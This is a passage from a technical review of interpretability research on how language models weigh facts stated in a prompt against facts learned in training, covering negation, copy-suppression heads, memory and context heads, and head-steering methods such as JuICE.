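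Subtracting $b$ and stopping the heads from attending to the first token raised the probability of the right capital in GPT-2 Small from 5.53% to 25.93%. The experiment shows that the last layer was suppressing the answer. This is consistent with Balogh's finding that setting influential neurons in that layer to zero boosted the right answer.

Lv and colleagues interpret the damping as protection against overconfidence, since training heavily penalises confident wrong answers. They saw the fall in other models too, up to Llama-2 7B, but tested their account of the MLP only in the GPT-2 family and call it anecdotal. Some of the fall may simply reflect uncertainty about how the sentence will continue. Without examples in the prompt, the model often predicts a safe word such as "not" after "is", and with one or two examples of countries and capitals, the probability of "Paris" falls less. Under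 either explanation, the process favours common words over a specific answer, so it would reduce the probability of a wrong capital in much the same way.

### Negation

A prompt can itself rule out an answer. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) considered two ways a model could complete prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". It could recall animals in general and suppress the amphibians. Or, in what they call construction, it could combine "not" and "amphibian" into a new representation that favours other animals, such as mammals.

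They found signs of both in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Early layers carry information about "not" to the word it negates, and attention in the middle layers then moves the result to the end of the prompt. When they ablated attention there by letting heads attend only to the first and current tokens, accuracy fell sharply around layer 14 of Llama. They then used the logit lens to read the ten tokens each attention layer promoted most and the tokens it lowered most, and had another language model judge whether these were related to the concept.

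In more than 80% of examples, at least one layer promoted something that fitted the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas". In more than 30%, at least one layer lowered tokens related to the original concept, such as "European" for "not in Europe". Zhou and colleagues conclude that construction contributes more. These percentages count how often the lens revealed each process, so they only roughly indicate how much each one changed the answer.

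Other heads counteract some of this suppression. Six open models favored the right completion on 92 to 97% of prompts without a negation, but on only 45 to 58% of those with one. Yet adding the negation shifted the logits in the right direction at least 95% of the time. The team traced many of the errors to heads in the middle and late layers that promote words associated with the concept, such as "frog" after "amphibian", with or without a preceding "not". Ablating attention from a suitable layer onwards raised Llama's accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%.

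In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models negated questions about specific facts, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When models had answered the ordinary question correctly, they gave the same answer to the negated one in 37 to 71% of cases, depending on the model. GPT-5.6 Luna did so about half the time. Models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it.

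In Gemma 3 12B, Yoon and colleagues found that negation weakens the recall of "Madrid". Certain middle-layer heads attend less to "Spain" and so bring less information about the answer to the end of the prompt. Other heads attend more to "the capital of", which keeps the answer within the right category, and some MLP neurons promote a particular alternative such as "Paris". Copy suppression instead subtracts from a prediction that earlier layers have already made. The copy-suppression head L10H7 also responds to the prediction it suppresses, whereas the negation mechanism often doesn't become strong enough to counter a confident prediction.

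The mechanism seems to use a general signal that does not depend on which answer should be excluded. Yoon and colleagues compared the vector at the final position with and without the negation and found that it changed in nearly the same direction whatever the question was about. At layer 22, the average cosine similarity between each change and the mean change was 0.853. Subtracting the mean change restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. A general signal is enough when the prompt contains the word "not". "The capital of Poland is London" contains no such word, so to reject it, a model would need a signal that depends on what it has learned about Poland.

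## When the prompt contradicts a remembered fact

When a prompt gives London as the capital of Poland, a model could copy London, recall Warsaw, or suppress either one. Three linked studies examined how these processes combine, using the gap between the logits of the two answers:

$$G = z_{\text{context}} - z_{\text{memory}}$$

If $G$ is positive, the context answer has the higher logit. Its probability is $1/(1+e^{-G})$ if we ignore all other tokens. As before, we can split $G$ into contributions from each head and MLP layer. But a head can reduce $G$ either by raising the logit of Warsaw or by lowering the logit of London. $G$ alone does not show which, and the three studies disagree mainly about this.

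### Training frequency and model size

Yu and colleagues expected models to give the memory answer more often for countries that appeared often in their training data. They counted mentions of each country and capital in the Pile, the Pythia models' training data, and sorted their 62,992 prompts into ten groups by frequency. As expected, the models gave more memory answers for frequently mentioned countries. They also repeated the prompt's false capital more often when it was rare, such as Palikir, than when it was common, such as Beijing, whichever country the prompt asked about. This may be because the models link Beijing firmly to China, but the experiment did not test this.

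Larger models answered from memory more often, up to the largest one tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters. The increase appeared first for the countries mentioned most often, then for those mentioned less often as the models grew.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the experiment on 31 models and mostly confirmed both trends, although the effect of a country's frequency disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. With the original wording, those two models gave the memory answer in 0.0% and 2.1% of cases, so there were almost no memory answers for frequency to affect. When the question was reworded as "Of course, the capital of Poland is", both gave the memory answer about 95% of the time. A low rate of memory answers therefore does not show that a model lacks the fact or generally prefers the prompt.

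### Scaling a single attention head

To find out what controls the choice, Yu and colleagues calculated each head's contribution to $G$ in Pythia-1.4B. They used 100 prompts where the model had given the context answer and 100 where it had given the memory answer. The contributions varied between batches of prompts, but some heads consistently contributed towards the memory answer and others towards the context answer. Yu and colleagues called these memory heads and context heads.

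They then multiplied a head's output by a number $\alpha$. If the head normally contributes $g$ to the gap, its direct contribution changes by

$$(\alpha - 1)\,g$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 0 removes the head. For L15H7, the memory head Yu and colleagues chose, the most effective value was −0.7. This goes further than removing the head, though they describe it as turning the head down. The head's usual contribution in favour of Warsaw over London now favours London instead, at 70% of the strength.

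On the full set of prompts, this change raised the share of context answers from 26% to 86.2% (the paper's abstract gives 88%) and cut memory answers from 43% to 4%. It also removed the effect of frequency, so the model repeated a false capital about as often for a common country as for a rare one.

Pushing the model towards memory was harder. Strengthening the same head raised memory answers only from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention may not be enough if MLP layers supply the facts. Strengthening a context head was also less effective than reversing the memory head. It raised context answers by 12 percentage points but lowered memory answers by about 20, so some memory answers must have been replaced by answers that matched neither the context nor the model's memory.

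Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, found a similar asymmetry in three newer models with one or two billion parameters. They used a steering vector, which is added to a model's activations to change its behaviour in a chosen way. They built it by comparing activations on sentences that made a false claim about a subject with those on sentences that mentioned the same false answer in an unrelated setting. Multiplying the vector by −3 was enough to make the models copy at several positions in the prompt. Restoring recall took a multiplier of 30, worked only at the tokens of the false answer and made the output less fluent.

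### What the memory head does

The wording of the model's answers suggests that L15H7 has a less specific effect than switching between memory and context, though the result for L15H7 makes it look like such a switch. Before the change, only 7,961 answers began with "The capital of [country] is". Afterwards, 57,440 did, more than 90% of the total, and 92% of those gave the context answer.

When the prompt falsely gave Tirana as the capital of Antigua and Barbuda, the unmodified model answered that the country was its own capital. With the head reversed, the model copied the false sentence from the prompt. Of the unmodified model's answers that named neither city, 77% just repeated the country's name. Part of the rise in context answers may therefore come from a general increase in copying the prompt's wording. Yu and colleagues similarly propose that the change makes the model attend more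 to the prompt, but they did not test this.

Yu and colleagues also examined what L15H7, the memory head, can write to the residual stream. They used singular value decomposition to split the head's OV matrix into separate directions, ordered by how strongly the head writes them, and multiplied these directions by the unembedding matrix. Many of the top tokens were geographical, such as "Naples", "Greece" and "Nebraska". For a context head in layer 19, the top tokens were mostly punctuation and fragments of words. They concluded that the memory head promotes geographical information instead of representing truth in general.

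A test on CounterFact, which covers many other relations, supports this conclusion. Scaling the same heads by the same values of $\alpha$ made both memory answers and context answers less common, and the model gave more answers that were neither. But geography may not fully explain the effect even for capitals. Yu and colleagues found a similar effect on the capitals when they scaled another head, L11H11, though the tokens it promotes form no clear group.

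### Where the gap opens

Ortu and colleagues studied a wider range of facts, with prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 Small ranked the false answer above the true one in 96% of 10,000 prompts.

They used the logit lens to follow both answers through the model. In the early layers, the logit of "Apple" was highest at the subject, "iPhone", and the logit of "Google" was highest at the word "Google" itself. At the second mention of the subject, the first MLP layer raised the true answer's logit from an average of 0.9 to 1.93. This fits the enrichment that Geva and colleagues described, though the logit lens is least reliable in early layers.

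At the last position, the logits of both answers rose from below 1 to about 15. The false answer's logit began to exceed the other's after the fifth of the 12 layers. Fouilhé and colleagues later measured the gap between the two logits in the same way in four model families, using prompts about capitals, and found that it became large only in the second half of each network.

In GPT-2 Small, most of the gap came from the attention layers, which almost always contributed more than the MLPs. A few heads accounted for much of this. Two heads in layer 7 supplied 75% of that layer's contribution in favour of the false answer, and two heads in layer 9 supplied 65% of layer 9's. The last attention layer instead reduced the gap by about 0.8.

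### Heads that lower the false answer

L10H7 and L11H10, the negative heads from the sentence about Mary and John, did most to reduce the gap. L10H7 supplied 33% and L11H10 37% of the total attention-head contribution favouring the true answer over the false one.

Both heads attended mainly to "Google", as the heads that copied it did. L10H7 lowered the false answer's logit by 1.13 on average and L11H10 lowered it by 1.05, the two largest reductions of any head in the model. Neither raised the true answer's logit, as a head that read "iPhone" and recalled "Apple" would. We would expect this from copy suppression, which McDougall and colleagues had already identified in L10H7.

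The finding matters for methods that use attribution to explain an answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) ranks heads using Yu and colleagues' calculation, then highlights the words the chosen head attends to. If a model answers "Apple" and the chosen head is one like L10H7, the method would highlight "Google" because the head lowered that word's logit.

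Removing both heads reduced the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Ortu and colleagues then strengthened the heads by multiplying their attention weight from the last position to the false answer by 5. This changed only two of the 33,264 attention values in GPT-2 Small but raised the share of true answers from 4% to about 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, changing three values raised it from 30% to about 50%.

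The effect depends on which heads are changed and on the multiplier. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, applied the same treatment to random heads in the same layers of GPT-2 Small, and with multipliers of up to 10 the model still mostly gave the false answer. With the right heads but a multiplier of 100, it gave the true answer only 70 times in 10,000. An attention weight can't normally exceed 1, but multiplying a weight of 0.3 by 5 gives 1.5, so even this moderate multiplier puts the head in a state it never reaches in normal use.

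### How much comes from repeating the sentence

The model did not recall some of the facts used in these experiments. Ortu and colleagues reported keeping only prompts that the model completed correctly without the false sentence. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) checked this in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* and found that GPT-2 Small's top prediction was the true answer for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts. For Pythia-6.9B, the figure was 9,137.

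The main result held after the correction. Dotsinski and colleagues built a new set of 6,098 prompts that met the condition and on which GPT-2 Small gave one of the two answers. The model still gave the true answer only 4.98% of the time. Strengthening the two heads raised this to 46.15%.

The wording of the prompt mattered more than this error in the data. In Ortu and colleagues' prompts, the second sentence repeats the first verbatim, which is ideal for an induction head. Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the second sentence with a question: "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. What company developed iPhone? Answer:". On 4,329 such prompts, GPT-2 Small gave the true answer 49.8% of the time without any change to its heads. Changing the opening word from "Redefine" to another, such as "Validate" or "Review", made much less difference, with true answers between 1.9% and 6.4% of the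 time.

Campregher and colleagues also broke up the repetition by changing the first sentence to the form "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google." and leaving the second unchanged. The number of true answers in 10,000 rose from 412 to 2,186, and it reached 7,651 when they also set the two heads to five times their normal strength. Exact repetition therefore contributes a lot to the 96% rate at which GPT-2 Small gave the false answer.

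In the question format, strengthening the two heads reduced false answers from 2,171 to 175, but true answers rose only from 2,158 to 2,751. On the remaining 1,403 prompts, the model now gave neither answer. Making the false answer less likely produces the true one only if the true one is the next most likely. Dotsinski and colleagues report that 94% of the answers were true, but that figure leaves out these 1,403 prompts. Including them lowers the share to about 64%.

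### A worked example

An invented example shows how a head can change the answer without affecting recall. Suppose recall adds 4 to the logit of Warsaw, copying adds 6 to the logit of the city stated in the prompt, and a suppressing head subtracts 1.5 from the stated city's logit.

If the prompt states London, the logits are

$$z_{\text{London}} = 6 - 1.5 = 4.5, \qquad z_{\text{Warsaw}} = 4$$

London's logit is 4.5 and Warsaw's is 4, so London wins with a probability of 0.62 between the two. Doubling the suppression lowers London's logit to 3, and Warsaw then wins with a probability of 0.73. Someone who saw only the answers might conclude that the model had become better at recalling facts, but Warsaw's logit is 4 in both cases.

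Now suppose the prompt states Warsaw. Recall and copying both support the same city, which gives

$$z_{\text{Warsaw}} = 4 + 6 - 1.5 = 8.5$$

The main rival is now some common word that could also continue the text, rather than London. We assume this word is "the", with a logit of 3 in every case. The table shows the effect of strengthening the suppression under each prompt.

| Suppression | Prompt states London: Warsaw's probability against London | Prompt states Warsaw: Warsaw's probability against "the" |
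|---|---|---|
| Normal (1.5) | 0.38 | 0.996 |
| Doubled (3) | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Five times (7.5) | 0.996 | 0.38 |

Doubling the suppression helps a lot when the prompt is false and hurts slightly when it is true. At five times the normal strength, the model gives "the" a higher probability than a correct answer that it learned in training and that also appears in the prompt.

The example assumes the head subtracts the same amount under both prompts. But L10H7 attends more to a word when earlier layers predict it more strongly, so a real head might suppress Warsaw more under the second prompt, where recall and copying agree.

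### Testing the heads on true statements

The heads in the example respond only when the model is about to repeat a word. Ortu and colleagues' results would look much the same if L10H7 and L11H10 instead lowered "Google" because they detected that it was false. Every prompt in the experiment contained a false statement, so the results cannot be used to distinguish these explanations.

Campregher and colleagues tested whether the heads respond to falsehood or suppress copying in general by replacing each false answer in the prompt with the true one, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Strengthening the heads should have little effect on these prompts if they respond to falsehood, but should make the model worse if they suppress copying in general.

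Increasing the heads' attention to the stated answer made the models give the true answer less often. In GPT-2 Small, the share of true answers dropped below 90% when this attention was five times its normal value, and below 70% at ten times. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at ten times. The wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also". The decline was steady and began at low multipliers, so extreme settings alone don't explain it.

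Wiegman, Perotti and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, came to a different conclusion about GPT-2. They describe the same heads as "copy regulators" that penalise copying false information and reward copying true information. If so, strengthening the heads should help when the prompt states the truth. Campregher and colleagues' experiment tests this prediction directly. The result contradicts it but fits McDougall and colleagues' account of L10H7 in ordinary text.

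Some other part of the model could still respond to falsehood, since the experiment covered only two heads in GPT-2 Small and three in Pythia-6.9B. Ortu and colleagues had selected these heads because the heads favoured true answers when the prompt was false, and general copy suppression is enough to produce that pattern. The experiment also shows why a method for making models more accurate needs testing on true prompts as well as false ones.

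### Subjects that contain the answer

Many of the prompts had another weakness. CounterFact includes many products whose names begin with the maker's name, such as "Microsoft Office 2007", so the model can find the true answer in the subject and does not need to recall it.

Campregher and colleagues found that the subject contained the true answer in 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts. With the two heads at ten times their normal strength, GPT-2 Small gave the true answer for 71% of these prompts, but for only 23% of the others. For 45% of the others, it gave neither the true answer nor the false one.

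Much of the apparent return to memory in GPT-2 Small may therefore have been a switch from copying one word in the prompt to copying another. Once the logit of "Google" was lowered, the next most likely word could be "Microsoft" because it appears in the product's name. Dotsinski and colleagues found the same pattern when they sorted the prompts by topic. Strengthening the heads made the true answer more likely than the false one in categories such as cars and computers, where product names often contain the answer. In most other categories, such as arts and entertainment, the false answer remained more likely.

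The evidence of recall is better for Pythia-6.9B. Ortu and colleagues selected a separate set of prompts for this model, and the subject contained the answer in only 28.6% of them. On the other prompts, strengthening three heads raised the share of true answers from about 30% to about 40%. This gain is real, but it is about half the rise they reported for the full set, from 30% to 50%.

Ortu and colleagues also found that the models gave the true answer more often when it was more similar to the false one. They measured similarity using word vectors from Word2Vec, an older model. For the most similar pairs, Pythia-6.9B gave the true answer in almost 45% of cases. Ortu and colleagues did not establish why similar pairs produced more true answers, and the prompts may also have differed in other ways, such as their topic.

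### Heads that work for certain kinds of answer

L15H7, the memory head that Yu and colleagues reversed, seemed to specialise in geography. Campregher and colleagues sorted the CounterFact prompts by type of subject and type of answer to look for similar specialisation.

In GPT-2 Small, the most influential heads contributed in every category, but the size of their contribution depended far more on the type of answer than on the type of subject. L10H7 and L11H10 favoured the true answer over the false one in every category.

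Heads in Pythia-6.9B varied much more. L20H18, which did the most to favour true answers overall, mattered mainly when the answer was a place or a language, and the directions in its OV matrix also correspond to words for places and languages. L21H7 had its effect when the answer was an organisation, but its OV matrix promotes words about food, clothing and hobbies, whose meanings do not explain why the head is useful for organisations.

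One head, L24H5, pushed the model toward the false answer when the answer was a place and toward the true answer when it was a language. Its average contribution to the gap between the two answers was only 0.03 across the whole dataset, so a search based on averages would probably miss it. Its contributions on individual prompts had a standard deviation of 0.78, which is large for a single head in this model.

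Campregher and colleagues suggest that heads become more specialised as models grow, but they compared only two models, which also differ in architecture and training data. They also caution that places and languages are closely related categories, as with "England" and "English". Still, the results make it harder to argue that any of these heads controls truthfulness in general. If L20H18 responded to a statement's falsehood, it should help with false claims about who made the iPhone as well as about the capital of Poland.

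## Whether attention heads keep the same role across prompts and models

The memory head that Yu and colleagues found in Pythia-1.4B controlled answers about capitals but not about other facts. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, however, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) concluded that they had identified "universal memory and context heads". They found these heads by testing capitals, then removed them to change answers about other relations as well.

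### Finding the heads by path patching

Jin and colleagues used the same kind of prompt, a false sentence about a capital followed by a question, and kept only capitals that the model knew. They first used attention knockout on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. When GPT-2 XL answered from memory, blocking the last position from attending to the false capital made the memory answer more likely, while blocking its attention to the country's name in the same sentence made that answer less likely. In the Poland prompt, the false sentence would therefore help both answers, because the model could copy "London" from it and use its mention of "Poland" to recall Warsaw.

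To find the heads responsible, they used path patching:

1. Run the Poland prompt and save the output of every head.
2. Replace "London" with a placeholder for an unknown word, run the prompt again and save the outputs.
3. Run the original prompt with every head held at its output from step 1, except for one head, which gets its output from step 2.

The head's score for the context answer is how far the gap between the two answers falls:

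$$S_c(h) = \big[P(\text{London}) - P(\text{Warsaw})\big]_{\text{original}} - \big[P(\text{London}) - P(\text{Warsaw})\big]_{\text{patched}}$$

averaged over many prompts. A high score means that the head favours London when it can read "London". A similar procedure scores heads for the memory answer. To make a model follow the prompt, the team set the heads that worked most against the context answer to zero. To make it answer from memory, they removed those that worked most against the memory answer.

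Across eight models with up to 13 billion parameters, removing attention heads raised the average share of memory answers about capitals from 49.7% to 93.7%, or of context answers from 50.3% to 88.8%, depending on which heads were removed. The same heads affected other relations less. In GPT-2 XL, removing them raised memory answers from 59.2% to 97.9% for capitals, from 42.2% to 74.4% for official languages and from 41.5% to 53.1% for continents. These results only weakly support calling the heads universal, because all the relations tested were geographical and Campregher and colleagues found that heads can specialise in places and languages.

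In *CUB*, Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested the method independently. When a one-sentence passage contradicted what the models had learned, removing memory heads made them follow the passage almost perfectly, but so did changing the instructions in the prompt. Neither method helped as much on Wikipedia passages or on web evidence for fact-checking. Models without their memory heads did worse than unmodified ones when the passage was irrelevant to the question. Jin and colleagues had warned that the heads might have other functions and acknowledged that they had not measured the side effects of removing them.

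### Heads that switch roles

In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) asked whether heads keep their roles when a fluent passage supports the false claim. They removed heads from Gemma-2B one at a time and measured how the probability of each answer changed. The table shows the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the context answer in substitution conflicts.

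| Head removed | Substitution: context answer | Substitution: memory answer | Coherent: context answer | Coherent: memory answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L8H0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| L15H6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| L9H3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| L13H5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

The last two heads have opposite effects in the two kinds of prompt. Removing L9H3, for example, helps the context answer when the prompt contains one false sentence, but helps the memory answer when it contains a coherent passage. Li and colleagues call all four heads "context heads" in the substitution case, but they would be memory heads there by Jin and colleagues' definition, because removing them helps the context answer. This difference in naming does not affect the reversal.

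Whole layers showed a similar pattern. Removing the attention or MLP part of almost any layer made the memory answer less likely when there was no conflict, and more likely in a coherent conflict. Removal made the memory answer more likely in all three kinds of prompt for only 6 of 26 attention layers and one MLP layer. Some of this pattern may come from measuring probabilities. Almost any disruption can raise a probability that starts near 0, as the memory answer's did in coherent conflicts, or lower one that starts near 1. Measuring logit differences would have reduced this problem. But disruption alone would not explain why L8H0 and L15H6 kept their roles while the other two heads switched.

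Another problem was that removing more heads did not always help more. In coherent conflicts, the memory answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the head with the largest individual effect raised this to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24. Removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14, although removing any one of them alone raised it. Path patching would not detect this, because it holds the other heads fixed while testing one. When a head is removed, later heads receive a different residual stream and may produce different outputs.

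Li and colleagues illustrate this with a two-layer transformer that has one head per layer. The first is a previous-token head. The second can copy, like an induction head, but it can also attend to a subject and write the remembered fact. When a prompt allows both, the model gives the memory answer if

$$e^{C_2}\,C_4 > e^{C_1}\,C_3$$

and the copied answer otherwise. Here $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the second head's attention scores for the token it could copy and for the subject, while $C_3$ and $C_4$ are how strongly it writes the copied and the remembered answer. In a simplified version of the model, they proved that ordinary training can produce such a head.

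If the model copies from the prompt instead of recalling the fact, both heads look like context heads, so a researcher who wants the answer from memory might remove both. But removing only the first head would make the second recall the fact, because it could no longer find the token to copy. Removing the second head as well would prevent that recall.

### Running the model twice

Their remedy is to measure what the heads do before changing anything. The method, JuICE (Just Run Twice), first scales each head up or down on a few examples. It keeps only heads for which the same change helps, or at least does no harm, in every type of conflict, and then takes the best few, typically five. At test time, it runs the prompt once and saves these heads' outputs, $h^{(1)}$. In a second run, it adds a scaled copy to each head's new output:

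$$h^{(2)} + \alpha\, h^{(1)}$$

A negative $\alpha$ subtracts what the head wrote in the first run. In the two-layer example, this subtracts the second head's original contribution to the copied answer but keeps the recall that appears after the first head changes.

The table gives the share of correct answers from memory, averaged over six relations, including athletes' sports and company founders. Both methods used attention heads identified on the capitals relation. The one-run version of JuICE does not use the saved outputs.

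| Model and method | No conflict | Substitution | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, unmodified | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Jin and colleagues' pruning | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| JuICE, one run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
| JuICE, two runs | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, unmodified | 82.5% | 25.9% | 0.2% |
| Jin and colleagues' pruning | 80.6% | 82.0% | 54.5% |
| JuICE, one run | 80.2% | 74.4% | 71.1% |
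| JuICE, two runs | 82.2% | 82.5% | 83.0% |

JuICE can also make a model follow the prompt more often. On five datasets where the correct answer comes from following the prompt, it raised Gemma's average accuracy from 45.0% to 66.2%, compared with 60.0% for pruning.

Li and colleagues say that pruning attention heads identified with prompts about capitals does not work for prompts about company headquarters. Their results support this for Gemma but not for Llama 2. In Llama 2, pruning these heads raised correct answers about headquarters from 1.1% to 74.0% in substitution conflicts, almost the same as JuICE. In coherent conflicts it reached only 12.1%, compared with 73.6% for JuICE. For Llama 2, changing the format of the false claim therefore mattered more than changing the relation from capitals to headquarters.

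JuICE discards heads that fail in any of the formats, so its success does not show that most heads have stable roles. It also requires someone to decide beforehand whether the model should follow the prompt or its memory.

Even prompts labeled "coherent" can be very different. Jin and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite the false sentence about a capital as a short document, and unmodified Llama 2 7B still gave the memory answer 95.5% of the time. The same model never gave the memory answer with Li and colleagues' coherent passages about capitals. The two teams used different passages, and one team's prompts ended with a question while the other's ended with a sentence to complete.

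### Differences between 31 models

If small changes to a prompt can reverse a model's answer, they may also change a head's role. Fouilhé and colleagues measured how much answers depend on the model and the prompt across 31 models, but they did not test individual heads.

The rank correlation between model size and memory answers was 0.53 over all six relations. Part of this trend reflects what the models know. Even without any conflict, the GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models could not name any author in the book questions, so they had no memory answer to give. The correlation was about 0.8 for book authors but only 0.48 for capitals and 0.43 for official languages, which most of the models knew well. The trend also varied between model families. For company headquarters, larger Pythia models gave fewer memory answers.

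A country's frequency had no effect in the two largest Qwen3 models, and a scarcity of memory answers may not fully explain this. The base version of Qwen3-14B, which has not had post-training (the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant), gave memory answers for 21 to 32% of prompts in every frequency group and still showed no upward trend. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on far more text may learn even rare facts well. They also note that their word counts come from general web text and may not match Qwen's training data.

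Averaged over relations, post-training lowered the share of answers from memory by 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 and by 5.0 in the Reasoning versions of Ministral-3, but raised it by 20.9 in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3. For the book-author relation, the share fell by 59.8 points in Qwen3-8B and rose by 61.6 in Ministral-3 8B Instruct. All the models received plain text without the usual chat format and could write only ten tokens, so these figures may not reflect how the assistant and reasoning versions behave in normal use.

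The paper gives two figures for the effect of wording. The main text reports that the "Of course" wording raised Qwen3-14B's memory answers by 95 points. The abstract gives "up to 80 percentage points" without naming the comparison. The closest match is a separate test on Pythia models, in which wording changed the share of context answers by at least 80 points.

Irrelevant text also had a large effect. In Pythia-2.8B, putting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised context answers from 29% to 93%. With the same text before the false sentence, the figure was 41%. This is hard to explain if the model copies whatever it read most recently. In other model families, the same filler often lowered context answers, by as much as 38.8 points in a Ministral-3 model. A coherent passage supporting the false claim raised context answers in all 31 models, by a median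 of 19 points.

### Why behavioural studies disagree

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tries to reconcile conflicting conclusions from earlier studies that looked only at models' answers. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct name in a passage with a false one, and models still answered from memory about 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the false answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to coherence, because a passage with one name swapped still contains details that fit the original name.

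The paper argues that the most important factor depends on the situation. The quality of the passage matters most when the model is given only a passage and a question. How well the model has learned the fact matters most when it has already given its own answer, and the instructions matter most when they specify which source to use.

Jeripity Venkata used 450 questions to test how often five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, follow a false sentence. Given a single false sentence, Claude followed it 99.1% of the time. This fell to 85.1% if Claude had first answered the question in an earlier turn. In that second case, Claude followed the false sentence for 95.3% of obscure subjects and 71.7% of well-known ones. The figures for Llama 4 Maverick were 84.6% and 53.8%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate hardly differed between the two groups.

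Instructions had the largest effect. All five models always gave the false answer when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge, with the same false sentence in the prompt, they gave the false answer from 6% (GPT-5.5) to 71% (DeepSeek V3) of the time.

The experiment did not vary coherence, but most of the models followed a bare sentence almost every time, so a fluent passage is not necessary. Without a document, the models answered only 40 to 62% of the questions correctly, so in many cases they had no correct memory for it to contradict. Once a model has given an answer, it can also copy that answer from the conversation. Jin and colleagues found that when the prompt stated both the true and the false capital, GPT-2 XL chose the true one 97.6% of the time, but it copied that answer from the prompt instead of recalling it from the country's name. So when a model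 keeps its answer despite a document that contradicts it, it may be copying the answer rather than recalling it.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) describes an experiment with DynamicQA, a dataset of facts that are fixed, change over time or are disputed. False passages swayed models more easily on fixed facts than on changing ones, even though a model most needs the prompt to correct its memory when facts change. Whether a fact changes predicted how easily models were swayed better than the fact's popularity did.

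Jeripity Venkata found that, after accounting for popularity, the number of edits to a subject's entry in Wikidata, an online database, did not predict whether models would follow the false sentence. This does not contradict DynamicQA's result, because Jeripity Venkata's questions were mostly about stable facts, such as who directed a film, and the edits could concern anything about the subject.

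The type of question and the language may matter too. In *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in ten languages. When a passage contradicted a model's correct answer from memory, the model kept its answer 13.4% of the time for questions about entities and 28.4% for questions that require reasoning. These two rates are not directly comparable, because the reasoning questions have only two possible answers and the passages for the two sets came from different sources. For entity questions, models kept their answer more often in Chinese (16.4%) than in Afrikaans (10.7%).

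A mechanistic experiment usually holds most of these factors constant by using one template, one relation and one language. *Task Matters* (2025) recommends adjusting the balance between context and memory to suit the task, which pruning a fixed set of heads cannot do.

### Which roles carry over

Copying heads carry over between relations better than the labels "memory head" and "context head" would suggest. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, used prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", in which the first sentence is true but makes "Tokyo" more likely as the next word. For each of 19 relations, they searched Llama-3.1-8B for 80 heads whose removal would undo this effect. They scored the result as

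$$R = \frac{M_{\text{heads removed}} - M_{\text{distracted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{distracted}}}$$

where $M$ is the logit difference between the right answer and the distracting one, and "clean" means without the first sentence. A score of 1 means full recovery.

The earlier paper *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) searched the same model separately for each task and, according to Zheng and Shi, concluded that the heads were largely specific to a relation. Their own results show a large set of heads shared across relations. Heads found by searching all relations together scored 1.46 on average, while heads found for each relation separately scored 1.40. Of the 80 shared heads, 75 also appeared in at least one of the separate searches. Heads that few searches found scored 0.08. There was still some specialisation, since heads found for one relation worked best on that relation.

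Studies of prompts that teach a task by example also found that some kinds of head are more stable than others. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that induction heads were largely the same across datasets, while heads linked to learning the task varied substantially. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) used prompts in which some examples contradicted others. In Qwen3-4B, two tasks shared 10 of the 20 late heads that most affected how the model resolved the contradiction, but only 4 of the 20 heads most sensitive to the conflicting evidence. None of these prompts contradicted a remembered fact, so the studies can show that copying heads are shared but not how those heads act in a knowledge conflict.

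A head can also pass several standard tests without carrying the information its label implies. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied heads that matter for tasks such as adding and subtracting clock times. In Qwen2.5-7B, restoring one head's normal output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage from removing the head. If the head carried the instruction to add, copying its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add. The copy raised the log probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.21, but a copy from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.34. The head's output carried something general about the prompt it came from. Quirke did not test knowledge conflicts, but a similar control would be useful there, since Jin and colleagues labeled heads by how altering or removing them changes the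 model's answers.

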